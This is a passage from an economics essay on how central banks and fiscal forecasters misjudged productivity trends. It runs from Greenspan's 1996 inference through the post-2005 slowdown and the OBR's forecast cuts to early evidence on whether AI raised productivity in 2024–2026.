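Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, used data on pay and consumption as well as productivity to detect changes in the productivity trend. Growth theory implies that the three share a common trend, so they estimated them together and let the economy switch between a high-growth and a low-growth regime. They found a clear switch to low growth in the early 1970s and another to high growth in the mid-1990s, and found that productivity data alone were not enough to establish either. Their later article, *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, reported that the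 model detects a change in trend within a year or two. It would therefore have detected the 1990s shift in 1997 or 1998, well before most forecasters raised their forecasts. But Kahn and Rich designed the model after both shifts, when they already knew what it should find.

### What Greenspan inferred in 1996

Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, reached a similar conclusion without a statistical model. His argument rests on how prices, pay and profits fit together. Prices rise about as fast as unit labour costs, which are pay growth minus productivity growth, plus any widening of profit margins. Turning that around gives:

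$$\text{productivity growth} \approx \text{pay growth} - \text{price growth} + \text{growth in profit margins}$$

If pay rises by 3.5% and prices by 1.5%, and wider profit margins account for half a point of the price rise, output per hour must have grown by about 2.5%. If the official figure is 1%, one of the numbers is wrong. In 1996 pay growth was picking up, prices were steady and profits were strong, so Greenspan concluded that the official productivity figure was too low.

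At the Federal Open Market Committee's meeting in December 1995, Alan Greenspan offered what he called a hypothesis, that computers were changing business in ways the statistics missed, mostly because "the data are lousy". He drew on the work of Paul David, an economic historian who had studied how slowly factories adapted to electricity. He also warned that it might take five to ten years to know whether the hypothesis was right (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011, *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*).

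In 1996 he asked two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to examine the official figures sector by sector. They found that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses, such as partnerships and sole traders, had been falling by about half a percent a year for two decades. Yet those businesses had stayed profitable, and firms that get less efficient for twenty years normally go bankrupt. The likelier explanation was that statisticians had overstated the rise in service prices and therefore understated output.

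The study supported only half of Greenspan's case. It implied that productivity growth had been higher than reported since the 1970s, but it found no acceleration. This mattered for interest rates because the staff had used the same flawed data to estimate how unemployment relates to inflation, so their models already allowed for a constant error. To explain why inflation was lower than the models predicted, Greenspan needed evidence that productivity growth had recently sped up, and he had only data on profits and prices and what business contacts told him.

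The staff had good reasons for caution. Unemployment was only 5.1% in August 1996, which in their models implied faster pay growth and then higher prices. As late as February 1997, they cut their estimate of trend growth in output per hour from 1.1% to 0.9%. They estimated that output per hour had risen at a 2.5% rate in the previous quarter, but they thought the faster growth would not last.

Before the September 1996 meeting, the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, reported that the Fed was split, with Greenspan and the other six governors willing to test the theory that the economy could grow faster without inflation. The Fed's minutes show a more cautious consensus. Members agreed that the figures for services were implausible and that true productivity growth was probably higher, but they also thought that rising costs would eventually push up prices "whatever the rate of productivity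 growth". Nearly all could support leaving interest rates unchanged while leaning towards an increase. They wanted more information, and they expected any rise in inflation to be small and gradual. According to Anderson and Kliesen, most of Greenspan's colleagues did not accept his theory, though they could support his policy.

### What followed for interest rates

The Fed kept its rate at 5.25% until March 1997, then raised it to 5.5% and left it there until a financial crisis led to three cuts in the autumn of 1998. Unemployment fell to an average of 4.5% in 1998 and 4.0% in 2000, and inflation did not rise sharply.

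By 1999 Greenspan and the Fed staff agreed that productivity had accelerated, and the debate shifted to how this affected demand. Faster productivity growth had raised expected profits, which pushed up share prices and encouraged firms to invest and households to spend. Fed governor Laurence Meyer cited a staff estimate that an extra 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth added half a point to demand growth. A staff simulation showed that a permanent rise in productivity growth lowers inflation only temporarily. Between June 1999 and May 2000 the Fed raised its policy rate from 4.75% to 6.5%. A recession began in March 2001.

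Greenspan therefore used the same discovery to justify both low interest rates and higher ones. The productivity forecast alone could not determine the policy, because the Fed also had to judge how much of the expected gain people were already spending.

### Why the gamble was safe, and how much was luck

Gorodnichenko and Shapiro (2006), in *Monetary Policy When Potential Output Is Uncertain*, estimated how the Fed had usually responded to inflation and unemployment, and found that interest rates in the late 1990s were well below what that pattern implied. Projecting the historical relationship between unemployment and inflation forward from the end of 1996 or 1997 gives much higher inflation than actually occurred. Professional forecasters underestimated growth throughout, and until 1998 they also overestimated inflation.

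Their explanation is that the public trusted the Fed to undo its mistakes. Suppose a central bank wants prices to rise by 2% a year but mistakenly lets them rise by 3%. If it aims for 2% again the next year, prices stay 1% higher permanently. It can instead aim for about 1%, which brings prices back to their original path. A firm that expects this correction has less reason to raise its prices today, even if it thinks the central bank is too optimistic about productivity.

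In Gorodnichenko and Shapiro's model, a bank that behaves this way can act on a wrong guess about potential output without causing much inflation. They offer three pieces of evidence that the Fed did so under Greenspan: its interest rates responded to the price level as well as to inflation, surprise rises in consumer prices tended to reverse, and Greenspan talked more about the price level than about inflation. The Fed had announced no such rule, so this evidence describes only its behaviour. The protection also depended on a record of low inflation, which the officials who now cite Greenspan as a precedent lack.

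Other economists give luck more of the credit. Gorodnichenko and Shapiro list luck and a possible fall in the equilibrium unemployment rate among the likely causes of the boom, citing the economist Gregory Mankiw on luck. The committee also discussed cheap imports and slow growth in the cost of staff benefits, neither of which Greenspan's productivity argument predicted. Greenspan told colleagues in March 2002 that the economy had reached a good position partly through good judgement and "in part by just plain luck".

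Cukierman and Lippi's *Endogenous Monetary Policy with Unobserved Potential Output* suggests a different kind of luck. When potential output rises and the central bank doesn't fully notice, it keeps policy tighter than it would with full information, which helps hold inflation down. On this view, the Fed's policy looked loose against the data of the time but was tight relative to what the economy could actually produce, and the forecasters' mistake helped keep prices stable.

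Greenspan's earlier predictions are the best reason to doubt that his method was reliable. He suggested in December 1992 that a lasting rise in productivity growth might have begun, and in March 1993 he said the pickup was probably "basically real". But output per hour grew an average of only 0.8% a year from 1993 to 1995, on revised figures. His predecessor Paul Volcker had called the staff's productivity forecast "pessimistic" in 1983, when electronics were also booming. The staff kept its forecast at about 1.25%, and growth in the 1980s turned out to be 1.4%.

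At least twice before 1995, senior officials had used business stories and booming equipment sales to argue for higher estimates, and both times the staff's low estimate was closer. That record made the staff's scepticism in 1996 reasonable. Greenspan was right about the growth that mattered most, but someone who had followed the same reasoning since 1983 would have been wrong for most of the period.

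### The productivity J-curve

The J-curve may delay AI's gains, and it is also one explanation of Solow's puzzle. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how it arises when statisticians leave out much of what firms invest in training and reorganisation.

Suppose a firm has 100 staff and an output of 100. In the first year it moves five people from production to redesigning its ordering system. It sells 95, so measured output per hour falls by 5%. But the redesign is worth about 5, which statisticians would count if it were a machine, so true output is still about 100.

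In the second year the five return to their old jobs, and the new system raises output to 103. Measured productivity rises by 8.4%, from 95 to 103, while true productivity rises by 3%. Measured growth is too low in the first year and too high in the second. TFP is also too high in the second year, because part of the gain is a return on the redesign, an asset that the capital figures leave out.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
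|---|---|---|---|
| Output sold | 100 | 95 | 103 |
| Uncounted investment | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Growth in measured output per hour | – | −5.0% | +8.4% |
| Growth in true output per hour | – | 0% | +3.0% |

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that the level of US TFP in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure after counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. They inferred the size of that investment from how much more investors pay for firms that own more computer capital. If investors overpay for technology firms, as they did in 1999, the method overestimates the hidden investment.

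The 1990s data contain more direct signs of the effect. A study by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt of several hundred large firms between 1987 and 1991 found that an extra dollar of computer capital raised output by 81 cents a year, or about 50 cents after depreciation, which is more than ordinary machines return. The most likely reason is that firms with many computers had also spent heavily on training and reorganisation, and the study attributed all of the gain to the computers. In October 1999 US statisticians began to count the software that firms buy as investment instead of a running cost. This was one of the changes that raised estimates of past GDP growth, and it added one previously uncounted asset to the official figures.

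The J-curve means that weak productivity data in the early years of a technology are poor evidence against it. But a useless technology would also produce weak data. Forecasters can't use the theory to tell a slow-starting technology from a useless one until the gains arrive, and it doesn't predict how long that takes.

### Steam and electricity

Steam and electricity can show whether today's assumptions for AI are large or small by historical standards. Nobody made official productivity forecasts when those technologies arrived, so they aren't evidence of how good forecasters are at spotting a new technology.

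James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. Early engines burned so much coal that they were worth using mainly where coal was cheap, such as at coal mines. British industry had about 35,000 horsepower of steam in 1800 and about 2 million in 1870, after railways had spread and high-pressure engines had made power much cheaper. Steam contributed most to productivity growth between 1850 and 1870, about 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent.

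The productivity gains from electricity took about 40 years to appear. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) Paul David reported that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Factories then ran all their machines from one large steam engine, through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

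The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Engineers could then place machines in the order the work required, put factories on a single floor and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Owners had little reason to make these changes until their old buildings wore out. By about 1920 electric motors supplied half of factory power. Annual TFP growth in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of motors.

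The table shows how much each technology contributed to annual growth in output per hour. The figures for steam and electricity are Crafts's estimates, and those for computing come from David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2013).

| Technology | Period | Contribution per year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.01–0.02 pp |
| | 1830–1850 | about 0.2 pp |
| | 1850–1870 | about 0.4 pp |
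| | 1870–1910 | about 0.3 pp |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | about 0.4 pp |
| | 1919–1929 | about 1.0 pp |
| Computing, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.8 pp |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.5 pp |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.6 pp |

Computing added more to productivity growth than steam ever did, and did so sooner. Between 1974 and 1995, when Solow could not see its effect, it added 0.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, about half the total. The effect was hard to see partly because other sources of growth had weakened at the same time, so a technology can contribute a lot while total growth is weak.

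The OBR's figure of 0.2 points for AI by 2031 is about what steam added between 1830 and 1850. The Bank of Canada's figure of 0.4 points on TFP, or about 0.6 on output per hour, is between what steam added at its best and what electricity added in the 1920s. Goldman Sachs's figure of 1.5 points equals what computing added in its best nine years.

The CBO adds only AI's contribution beyond ordinary technical progress, so the comparable figure for computing is the increase in its contribution after 1995, from 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points a year. That increase, about 0.7 points, is seven times the amount the CBO adds for AI.

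The table is unreliable as a forecast for two reasons. About half of computing's 1.5 points came from the industries that made chips, computers and software, and the rest from firms that used them. A country that buys its AI from abroad should expect mainly the gains from using it, so the American figures are a poor guide for Britain or the euro area. The table also includes only technologies that turned out to matter. Economists don't calculate the growth contribution of inventions that disappointed, so an average of past successes overstates the likely contribution of a new technology whose importance is still in doubt.

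## The slowdown after 2005 that forecasters kept missing

American productivity growth slowed soon after most forecasters had accepted that it had sped up. According to the CBO's (2023) review of its own forecasting record, output per hour outside farming grew by more than 3% a year for nearly a decade from 1997, then by 1.4% a year from 2006 to 2022. Forecasts that had been too low in the late 1990s became too high. Growth fell more in Britain than in America, and the OBR spent much of its first fifteen years cutting its forecast.

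### The American surplus that never came

In January 2001 the CBO projected federal budget surpluses totalling about $5.6 trillion from 2002 to 2011. The government instead ran deficits of about $6 trillion, a difference of nearly $12 trillion. Supporters of the 2001 tax cuts had cited the projected surpluses as evidence that the country could afford them.

Slower productivity growth explains little of the swing. The CBO later attributed more than two-thirds of it to laws Congress passed after the projection, including the tax cuts, spending on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and stimulus measures. The rest came from two recessions and other errors in forecasting the economy and tax receipts.

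A rough calculation puts an upper limit on productivity's share of the swing. Suppose the CBO had expected productivity to grow 3% a year for the whole decade, well above the 2.3% it projected in 2000. Productivity did grow that fast until 2005, so the shortfall starts in 2006, at 1.6 percentage points a year. By 2011 output is nearly 10% lower than expected, and the six annual shortfalls in output add up to about a third of one year's GDP. With GDP at about $15 trillion and federal revenue at about 18% of GDP, the lost revenue is roughly $0.9 trillion, less than a tenth of the swing.

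### What the CBO and the Fed expected

The CBO calculates a forecast's error by subtracting actual average growth over two or five years from the average it had projected. Its five-year forecasts of GDP growth made between 1979 and 2018 were too high by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The White House's were too high by 0.5 points, and those of the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts, by 0.1.

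These averages make the record look better than it was because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The CBO found that both it and the Fed tended to underestimate growth in the 1980s and 1990s and have tended to overestimate it since 2000. When the CBO squares its errors before averaging them, which prevents this canceling, its typical five-year error is 1.1 points.

Fed officials began publishing projections of longer-run growth in 2009, when most of them expected between 2.5% and 2.7% a year. By the second half of 2015 their median projection was 2.0%. The CBO estimates that potential output has grown by 2.0% a year since 2008, so the officials took about six years to reach the right figure.

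Forecasters also expected interest rates to be higher than they were. The CBO's five-year forecasts of the rate on three-month Treasury bills were too high by 1.2 percentage points on average, and the agency lists slower output growth among the likely reasons that rates fell. For a budget office, the two errors partly offset each other, because overestimating growth and interest rates leads it to overestimate both tax revenue and interest costs. A deficit forecast can therefore be about right even when the productivity forecast behind it is badly wrong.

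After a decade of disappointing growth, the CBO lowered its projections, and growth then exceeded them. In 2018 it projected that GDP would grow by an average of 2.0% a year from 2018 to 2024, but actual growth averaged 2.5% despite the pandemic, according to the blogger libertylensecon in *Hubris in Scorekeeping*. Over seven years, that difference makes the economy about 3.5% larger than projected. Part of the miss may have come from hours worked rather than output per hour, since GDP growth depends on both.

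### Britain's falling forecast

Output per hour in Britain grew 2.1% a year from 1998 to 2007, 0.6% from 2010 to 2019 and 0.4% from 2020 to 2024, according to the figures the OBR had in November 2025. The slowdown was worldwide, but Britain's was the largest in the G7.

The OBR kept expecting productivity growth to recover most of its earlier rate. By 2016 it forecast that productivity in 2020 would be 6.2% lower than it had expected in June 2010, a shortfall of about 0.6 percentage points a year, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The same article said the OBR's forecast of potential output for 2020 was 15% below the Treasury's forecast of March 2008, made just before the financial crisis.

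The table shows how far the OBR's medium-term assumption has fallen.

| Date of forecast | Medium-term growth in output per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 2015 | About 2.2% a year | Return to the rate before the financial crisis |
| November 2017 | 1.2% | More weight on the years since the crisis |
| March 2025 | About 1¼% | Roughly halfway between the rates before and after the crisis |
| November 2025 | 1.0% | Lower TFP growth, with little rebound from past shocks |

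The largest cut came in November 2017. The OBR puts it at 0.5 points, while Thwaites and Christensen put it at 0.6 because they compare the final year of the new forecast with that of the March forecast. They also count a cut of 0.1 points in March 2020, which the OBR attributed to continued weak growth and Brexit.

The OBR (2025) acknowledged in March 2025 that its forecasts had repeatedly been too optimistic, but it did not change its medium-term figure. It cited "data volatility" and "temporary factors", according to City AM's *Productivity growth twitchy in wake-up call for OBR and Reeves*. Its forecast that month showed growth in output per hour rising from 0.2% in 2025 to 1.1% in 2026, according to the London School of Economics article *Budget 2025* (2025). Earlier OBR forecasts also showed weak growth quickly returning to near its old rate.

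In November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% by lowering its forecast of TFP growth from 1.1% to 0.8%. Besides the missing rebound, it cited world trade, which had grown quickly before 2008 but was now likely to shrink relative to GDP, and the ageing population, which was moving workers into health and social care, where output per hour is lower. The 1.0% includes 0.2 percentage points for AI, so without AI the OBR would have forecast about 0.8%.

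### What a tenth of a point costs

Before the 2025 Budget, the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London think tank, estimated that each cut of 0.1 percentage points in forecast productivity growth would add about £7 billion a year to government borrowing (BBC, *Why does lower productivity mean tax rises are more likely?*). Other estimates are similar.

| Source | Cut in annual growth | Cost | Cost per 0.1 points |
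|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 0.1 points | £7 billion of borrowing | £7 billion |
| Thwaites and Christensen | 0.2 points | £14 billion in 2029–30 | £7 billion |
| Capital Economics | 0.2 points | About £20 billion | £10 billion |
| OBR, 2026 | 0.5 points | £40–50 billion by 2030–31 | £8–10 billion |
| OBR, November 2025 | 0.3 points by 2030 | £16 billion less revenue in 2029–30 | About £5 billion |

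In Thwaites and Christensen's calculation, cutting annual growth by 0.2 points for four years leaves output 0.8% lower. On GDP of about £3.6 trillion, that is £29 billion of lost output, and the government loses about half of it. A fifth year would add roughly another £4 billion to the government's loss, bringing their figure close to the estimate in Capital Economics' *Rachel Reeves squeezed by rising borrowing costs and spending pressures*, which applies the cut to all five years from 2025 to 2029. The OBR's £16 billion is lower per tenth of a point, probably because it counts only tax revenue and because growth was still below its medium-term rate for most of the forecast.

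Other changes to the forecast more than offset the revenue lost to lower productivity. The OBR had also raised its forecasts of wages and inflation, and it expected income to shift towards wages. It estimates that the government collects around 40% of labour income in tax but only about 17% of company profits, so forecast revenue for 2029–30 rose by £16 billion. Forecast spending rose by £22 billion, which left borrowing only £6 billion higher before any new policies. The £26 billion of tax rises that followed paid mainly for higher spending and a larger safety margin against the government's fiscal rule.

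That margin was £22 billion. At £7 billion for each tenth of a point, overestimating productivity growth by 0.3 points would use up almost all of it. But productivity is only one of the risks. Half of the OBR's four-year-ahead borrowing forecasts miss by more than £54 billion, and its largest recent errors had other causes. In March 2023 it forecast borrowing of £85 billion for 2024–25, but actual borrowing was £152 billion. The OBR attributed the difference mainly to inflation, interest rates and later decisions to spend more.

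### Was the 2025 cut too late or too deep?

Thwaites and Christensen argued in October 2025 that a cut to the productivity forecast was overdue. Outside the pandemic, growth in output per hour had not averaged more than 1% over any five-year period since 2008. They thought the halfway rule might still be reasonable, but less so as the years before the crisis grew more distant. Putting 70% of the weight on the weaker decade after the crisis gives 1.0%.

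The choice of weight is a judgement. The two decades' rates were 2.2% and 0.5%, so moving ten percentage points of weight from one to the other changes the forecast by 0.17 points. On the IFS's figure, that is about £12 billion of annual borrowing, more than the Chancellor's £9.9 billion margin before the Budget. Thwaites and Christensen wanted the OBR to review its productivity figure every year and publish its conclusions before the detailed forecasting began.

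Others thought the evidence for a cut was weak. Economists at Pantheon Macroeconomics, a consultancy, called a cut of more than 0.1 points "unreasonably pessimistic", according to City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway*. They thought AI might become the next general-purpose technology and noted strong business investment. *Navigating in the fog*, from the centre-left think tank IPPR, argued that the firmer data were exactly in line with the OBR's March path and that the Bank of England had recently become more optimistic.

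The two sides disagreed so much partly because nobody knew how productivity had changed in the previous year. A provisional official estimate showed output per hour falling by 0.8% in the four quarters to mid-2025, and a later one showed a fall of 0.5%. Thwaites and Christensen replaced the official employment survey with tax records and got a rise of 1.6%. Pantheon, also using payroll data, got 2.1%. The estimates differ by nearly three percentage points, ten times the cut under discussion. Thwaites and Christensen still wanted a cut because the official number of workers was about right by 2025, so faster growth in the latest year meant slower growth before it.

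The ONS revision of September 2026 helped the critics of the cut. It roughly doubled estimated productivity growth since the financial crisis, though Van Reenen (2026), in *Budget 2026*, points out that this is still only about half the pre-crisis average. He also reports research showing that output per worker has grown by 1.6% a year since Labour took office in 2024, compared with 0.3% in the previous decade. If the OBR applied its old halfway rule to growth of 2.1% before the crisis and the revised 1.0% for 2010 to 2024, it would get about 1.5%, which is higher than the forecast it abandoned in 2025.

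A higher productivity forecast would do little to improve the budget, though, because the ONS had revised hours down and left output almost unchanged. If the OBR raises its forecast of output per hour, it should also lower its forecast of hours, so GDP and tax revenue will hardly change. The cut may therefore have been too deep as a forecast of productivity, but not for planning taxes and spending.

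### Why the error repeats

An average of past growth is a natural guide when nobody can explain a slowdown, and the CBO still says the reasons for the one that began in 2006 are not fully understood. The OBR's *Productivity growth in the long-term*, published in 2018, cites Bank of England research showing that manufacturing and finance accounted for three-quarters of the fall in British productivity growth after the financial crisis. But if part of the earlier growth came from a boom in finance that wasn't going to return, an average that includes those years is too high.

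Long-term projections rely on averages even more. In 2018 the OBR assumed that productivity growth would rise to 2.0% a year from 2030–31, according to its *Productivity*. Growth would then average 1.8% over fifty years, between the rates of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The OBR's latest projection averages 1.4% over fifty years, which leaves output per hour about 18% lower at the end than under the 2018 assumption.

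Economic shocks give forecasters a reason to expect a rebound. When output per hour falls in a recession, some of the fall usually reverses, and for a year or two a temporary dip looks the same as a lasting change. In Britain, the financial crisis, Brexit, the pandemic and the energy shock of 2022 each provided a plausible explanation for another weak year. Similarly, the CBO notes that forecasters kept expecting American output to grow rapidly for several quarters after a recession, as it used to, although it has not done so since the early 1990s.

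ECB staff made the same mistake after the energy shock. Many European firms had kept their workers while sales were weak, so output per worker seemed likely to recover with demand. The staff projected that it would return to growth of around 1% a year, but it fell by almost 1% in 2023 and hardly grew in 2024.

Even without a recession, a change in trend takes years to see. The updating rule that Edge, Laubach and Williams tested on the 1990s moves the estimate of trend growth 11.5% of the way towards each year's actual growth. If a forecaster starts at 3% and growth drops to 1.4% and stays there, the rule gives 2.2% after six years and 1.9% after ten.

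A large cut to a forecast can also be politically difficult, since it can force a government to raise taxes within weeks. It is hard to show that this delayed the OBR's cut. The OBR reports no pressure from ministers in 2025, and it gave the Treasury its conclusions on productivity in August, more than three months before the Budget. American private forecasters, who have no budget to protect, made errors very similar to the CBO's. Politics shows most clearly in the White House's forecasts, which overestimated five-year growth by more than twice as much as the CBO's did. But the OBR's 1¼% forecast was well above most outside forecasts in 2025, including the Bank of England's, so caution about the consequences of a cut may have played some part.

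### Would a simpler forecast have done better?

The obvious alternative is to assume that recent growth will continue. The CBO's figures for four eras of American productivity growth allow a rough test of that assumption. The table compares two forecasts for each new era, one using the previous era's growth rate and the other using the average from 1948 to the start of the new era.

| New era | Forecast from the era just ended | Forecast from the average since 1948 | Actual growth |
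|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1996 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 1997–2005 | 1.5% | 2.2% | Just over 3% |
| 2006–2022 | Just over 3% | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Both forecasts fail at every turning point, but the long-run average does better at the last two, with errors of about 0.9 percentage points compared with at least 1.5 for the other forecast. Between turning points the other forecast should do better, because growth stays near the average for its era. In the era that began in 2006 that average was 1.4%, almost a point below the long-run average. But a few recent years are an unreliable guide to an era's average, especially just after a recession.

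There have been three turning points in 75 years, so a ten-year forecast made at a random date has roughly a two-in-five chance of including one. Extending the current era's growth should therefore work more often, but its errors are large when it fails. The test makes both methods look better than they would in practice, because a real forecaster doesn't have the revised data or know when one era ended and the next began.

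For Britain, the answer depends on which data one uses. On the figures available in 2025, the updating rule, starting from 2.2% in 2010, gives 1.2% at the end of 2017. The OBR cut its forecast to that figure in November 2017, from about 0.6 points higher in March. By the start of 2025 the rule gives 0.8%, while the OBR was still at 1¼%. Extending recent growth would have been more accurate still. Output per hour grew by 0.3% a year from 2008 to 2015, close to the 0.4% that the same data show for 2020 to 2024.

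The OBR's forecasts look much better on the revised figures. With growth of 1.0% a year since 2010, the updating rule gives 1.2% at the start of 2025, almost the same as the OBR's assumption before the cut. The forecast of 2.2% from about 2015 is still too high by more than a point. But the 1.2% forecast of November 2017, which looked too optimistic for nine years, is within about 0.2 points of the revised average. Extending the 0.3% would have given a forecast about 0.7 points too low.

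## How the AI forecasts compare with the data since 2023

It is too early to judge any forecast of what AI will add to productivity over ten years. Acemoglu's forecast runs to 2034 and the CBO's to 2036, and statistical offices don't measure AI's contribution to output per hour separately. But official forecasters also predicted GDP and overall productivity for 2024 to 2026, and those predictions can now be compared with outturns. Growth in the United States and Britain has mostly been faster than they expected. AI investment explains part of the unexpected growth in the United States, but economists still dispute how much the use of AI has added to output per hour.

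### What forecasters expected and what happened

The table shows Fed officials' median projections of GDP growth from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next.

| Projection made in | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| December 2024 | – | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| December 2025 | – | – | 2.3% |
| Outturn | about 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% in the first three quarters |

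The officials' growth forecast for 2024, a year before the data-centre boom had properly started, was a full point too low, and their forecast for 2025 was about right. Their forecast for 2026 will probably be too low again. American GDP grew by 0.6%, 0.6% and 1.1% in the first three quarters, according to Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026), which also gives US figures. The economy therefore grew as much in those nine months as the officials expected for the whole year.

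If GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the average of the first three, growth for the year will be about 3.1%, close to the White House's forecast of 3.2%, which looked too high in the summer. Comparing the average level of GDP in 2026 with the average in 2025 gives about 2.5%, so the accuracy of the White House forecast depends partly on the measure. The third-quarter figure, which stood at 0.8% in mid-November, could also change.

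Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but by only 0.3% in manufacturing, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported. These figures came out before GDP was revised up, so they will probably be revised up too.

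The CBO expects potential output per member of the labour force to grow by 1.6% a year from 2026 to 2030. GDP grew by 2.3% in the year to the third quarter. If hours rose by 0.2%, as they did in non-farm businesses in the year to the second quarter, output per hour across the economy rose by about 2%. That is above the CBO's rate, though one good year isn't enough evidence that potential output is growing faster.

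The CBO's baseline assumption that wages stay a steady share of GDP looks weaker. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.9% of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Output per hour rose 2.2% over the year, while hourly pay after inflation fell 0.1%. Higher energy prices explain some of that, but if the share stays this low, faster productivity growth will bring in less tax than the CBO's method implies.

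#### The euro area and Canada

Euro-area GDP rose by 1.3% in the year to the third quarter and hours by 0.5%, so output per hour grew by about 0.8%. The second-quarter figures, from Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.6% and employment up by 0.1%* (2026), give about 0.5%. Output per worker grew by about 0.9%, close to the 1% that ECB staff had expected to return soon after the energy shock, but roughly three years later than they expected.

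The euro area data show little sign of an AI boom. Investment fell by 0.2% in the third quarter, and a rise in firms' stocks of unsold goods accounted for all of the quarter's growth. Ireland also distorts the euro area total, because its GDP moves with the accounts of foreign multinationals. Irish GDP fell by 7.7% in the first quarter, then rose by 10.7% and 5.9% in the next two. The ECB's slow-adoption scenario adds about 0.3 points a year to output per hour, which would be too small to detect in data this uneven.

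Statistics Canada reports that Canada's GDP grew by 2.1% in 2024 and 1.9% in 2025 (*Provincial and territorial economic accounts, 2025*, 2026), and by 0.5% in the third quarter of 2026 (*Gross domestic product, income and expenditure, third quarter 2026*, 2026). These figures can't be used to test the Bank of Canada's forecast of "limited gains" from AI, because GDP also grows when a country has more workers, and many people moved to Canada between 2022 and 2024.

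#### Britain, where the answer depends on the survey

In March 2025 the OBR forecast that output per hour would grow by 0.2% in 2025 and 1.1% in 2026. The 2025 forecast looked about right on the old household survey. *UK national productivity trends* (Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen, 2026) reports that output per worker rose by only 0.3% in total from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 when workers are counted using that survey, but by 2.8% when they are counted using payroll records.

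The new official method gives much higher figures. Output per hour rose by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and output per worker rose by 2.0%, according to *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026). *Q3 2026*, by McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, gives the quarterly figures.

| Quarter | Growth in output per hour over a year | Level compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|
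| 2025 Q3 | 4.1% | +6.2% |
| 2025 Q4 | 1.6% | +6.3% |
| 2026 Q1 | 1.5% | +7.3% |
| 2026 Q2 | 1.7% | +7.5% |
| 2026 Q3 | 2.5% | +8.8% |

Productivity growth averaged 1.9% in the first three quarters of 2026, well above both the 1.1% that the OBR forecast in March 2025 and the trend in its November 2025 forecast, which rises from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% by 2030. AI may have helped, since the strongest contributors to third-quarter GDP growth were administrative services, information and communication, and professional services, which all use office software heavily.

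On the new method, British productivity has risen 8.8% since 2019, or about 1.2% a year. Despite a strong recent year, that is no faster than the 1.3% a year recorded from 2009 to 2019. The old method shows a rise of only 3.4% since 2019, about 0.5% a year, so a forecast of recovery would have looked wrong until November 2026.

### How much of the forecast revisions came from AI investment

Aldasoro and colleagues compared the October 2025 and June 2026 forecasts of 2026 GDP growth for 12 economies. They divided each revision between investment, private consumption and net exports (exports minus imports). Strong investment, which they link to AI, was an important reason for the upward revisions in several countries.

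Their breakdown can't isolate AI's contribution to the revisions, because the investment part counts all investment, including motorways as well as data centres. The investment part also misses some of AI's effect. When Korea sells memory chips to an American data centre, Korea's gain appears under net exports, and when rising AI share prices lead Americans to spend more, the gain appears under consumption. AI's contribution could therefore be smaller or larger than the investment part.

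The same economists offer indirect evidence. Since the end of 2023, business investment has grown faster in countries that scored well on an index of readiness for AI than in those that scored badly. But the comparison covers only 14 rich economies, and countries with good digital infrastructure and skilled workers might have attracted more investment even without AI.

US estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Money and Banking put the contribution of AI-related investment to GDP growth at about one percentage point by early 2026, just short of its 1999 peak. Their category covers all information-processing equipment, software, and research and development, including a hospital's new computers and a drug company's laboratory work.

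Aldasoro and colleagues use a narrower category and estimate that US spending on data centres and factories for computer equipment had reached 0.8% of GDP. Even if this spending started from zero, it can't have added much more than 0.8 percentage points to growth in total. That is under 0.3 points a year over three years, and subtracting imported chips lowers it further.

AI investment on the narrow definition could therefore explain a few tenths of a percentage point of the US growth surprise in 2026, a large share of the 0.3 points by which Fed officials raised their 2026 growth projection between December 2024 and December 2025. However, a forecaster who underestimated demand from this investment might still have been right about productivity.

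### Did AI speed up American productivity?

American output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, according to the BLS. The dispute is over the extra 0.6 points. The new rate is the same as the average since 1947, so the weak years before it may be what needs explaining.

#### AI use

The estimate from the St. Louis Fed's survey of workers is that generative AI adds up to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would account for two-thirds of the pick-up. That is hard to accept for the early part of the pick-up, because business productivity grew faster in 2024 (3.0%) than in 2025 (2.2%), when more people used AI.

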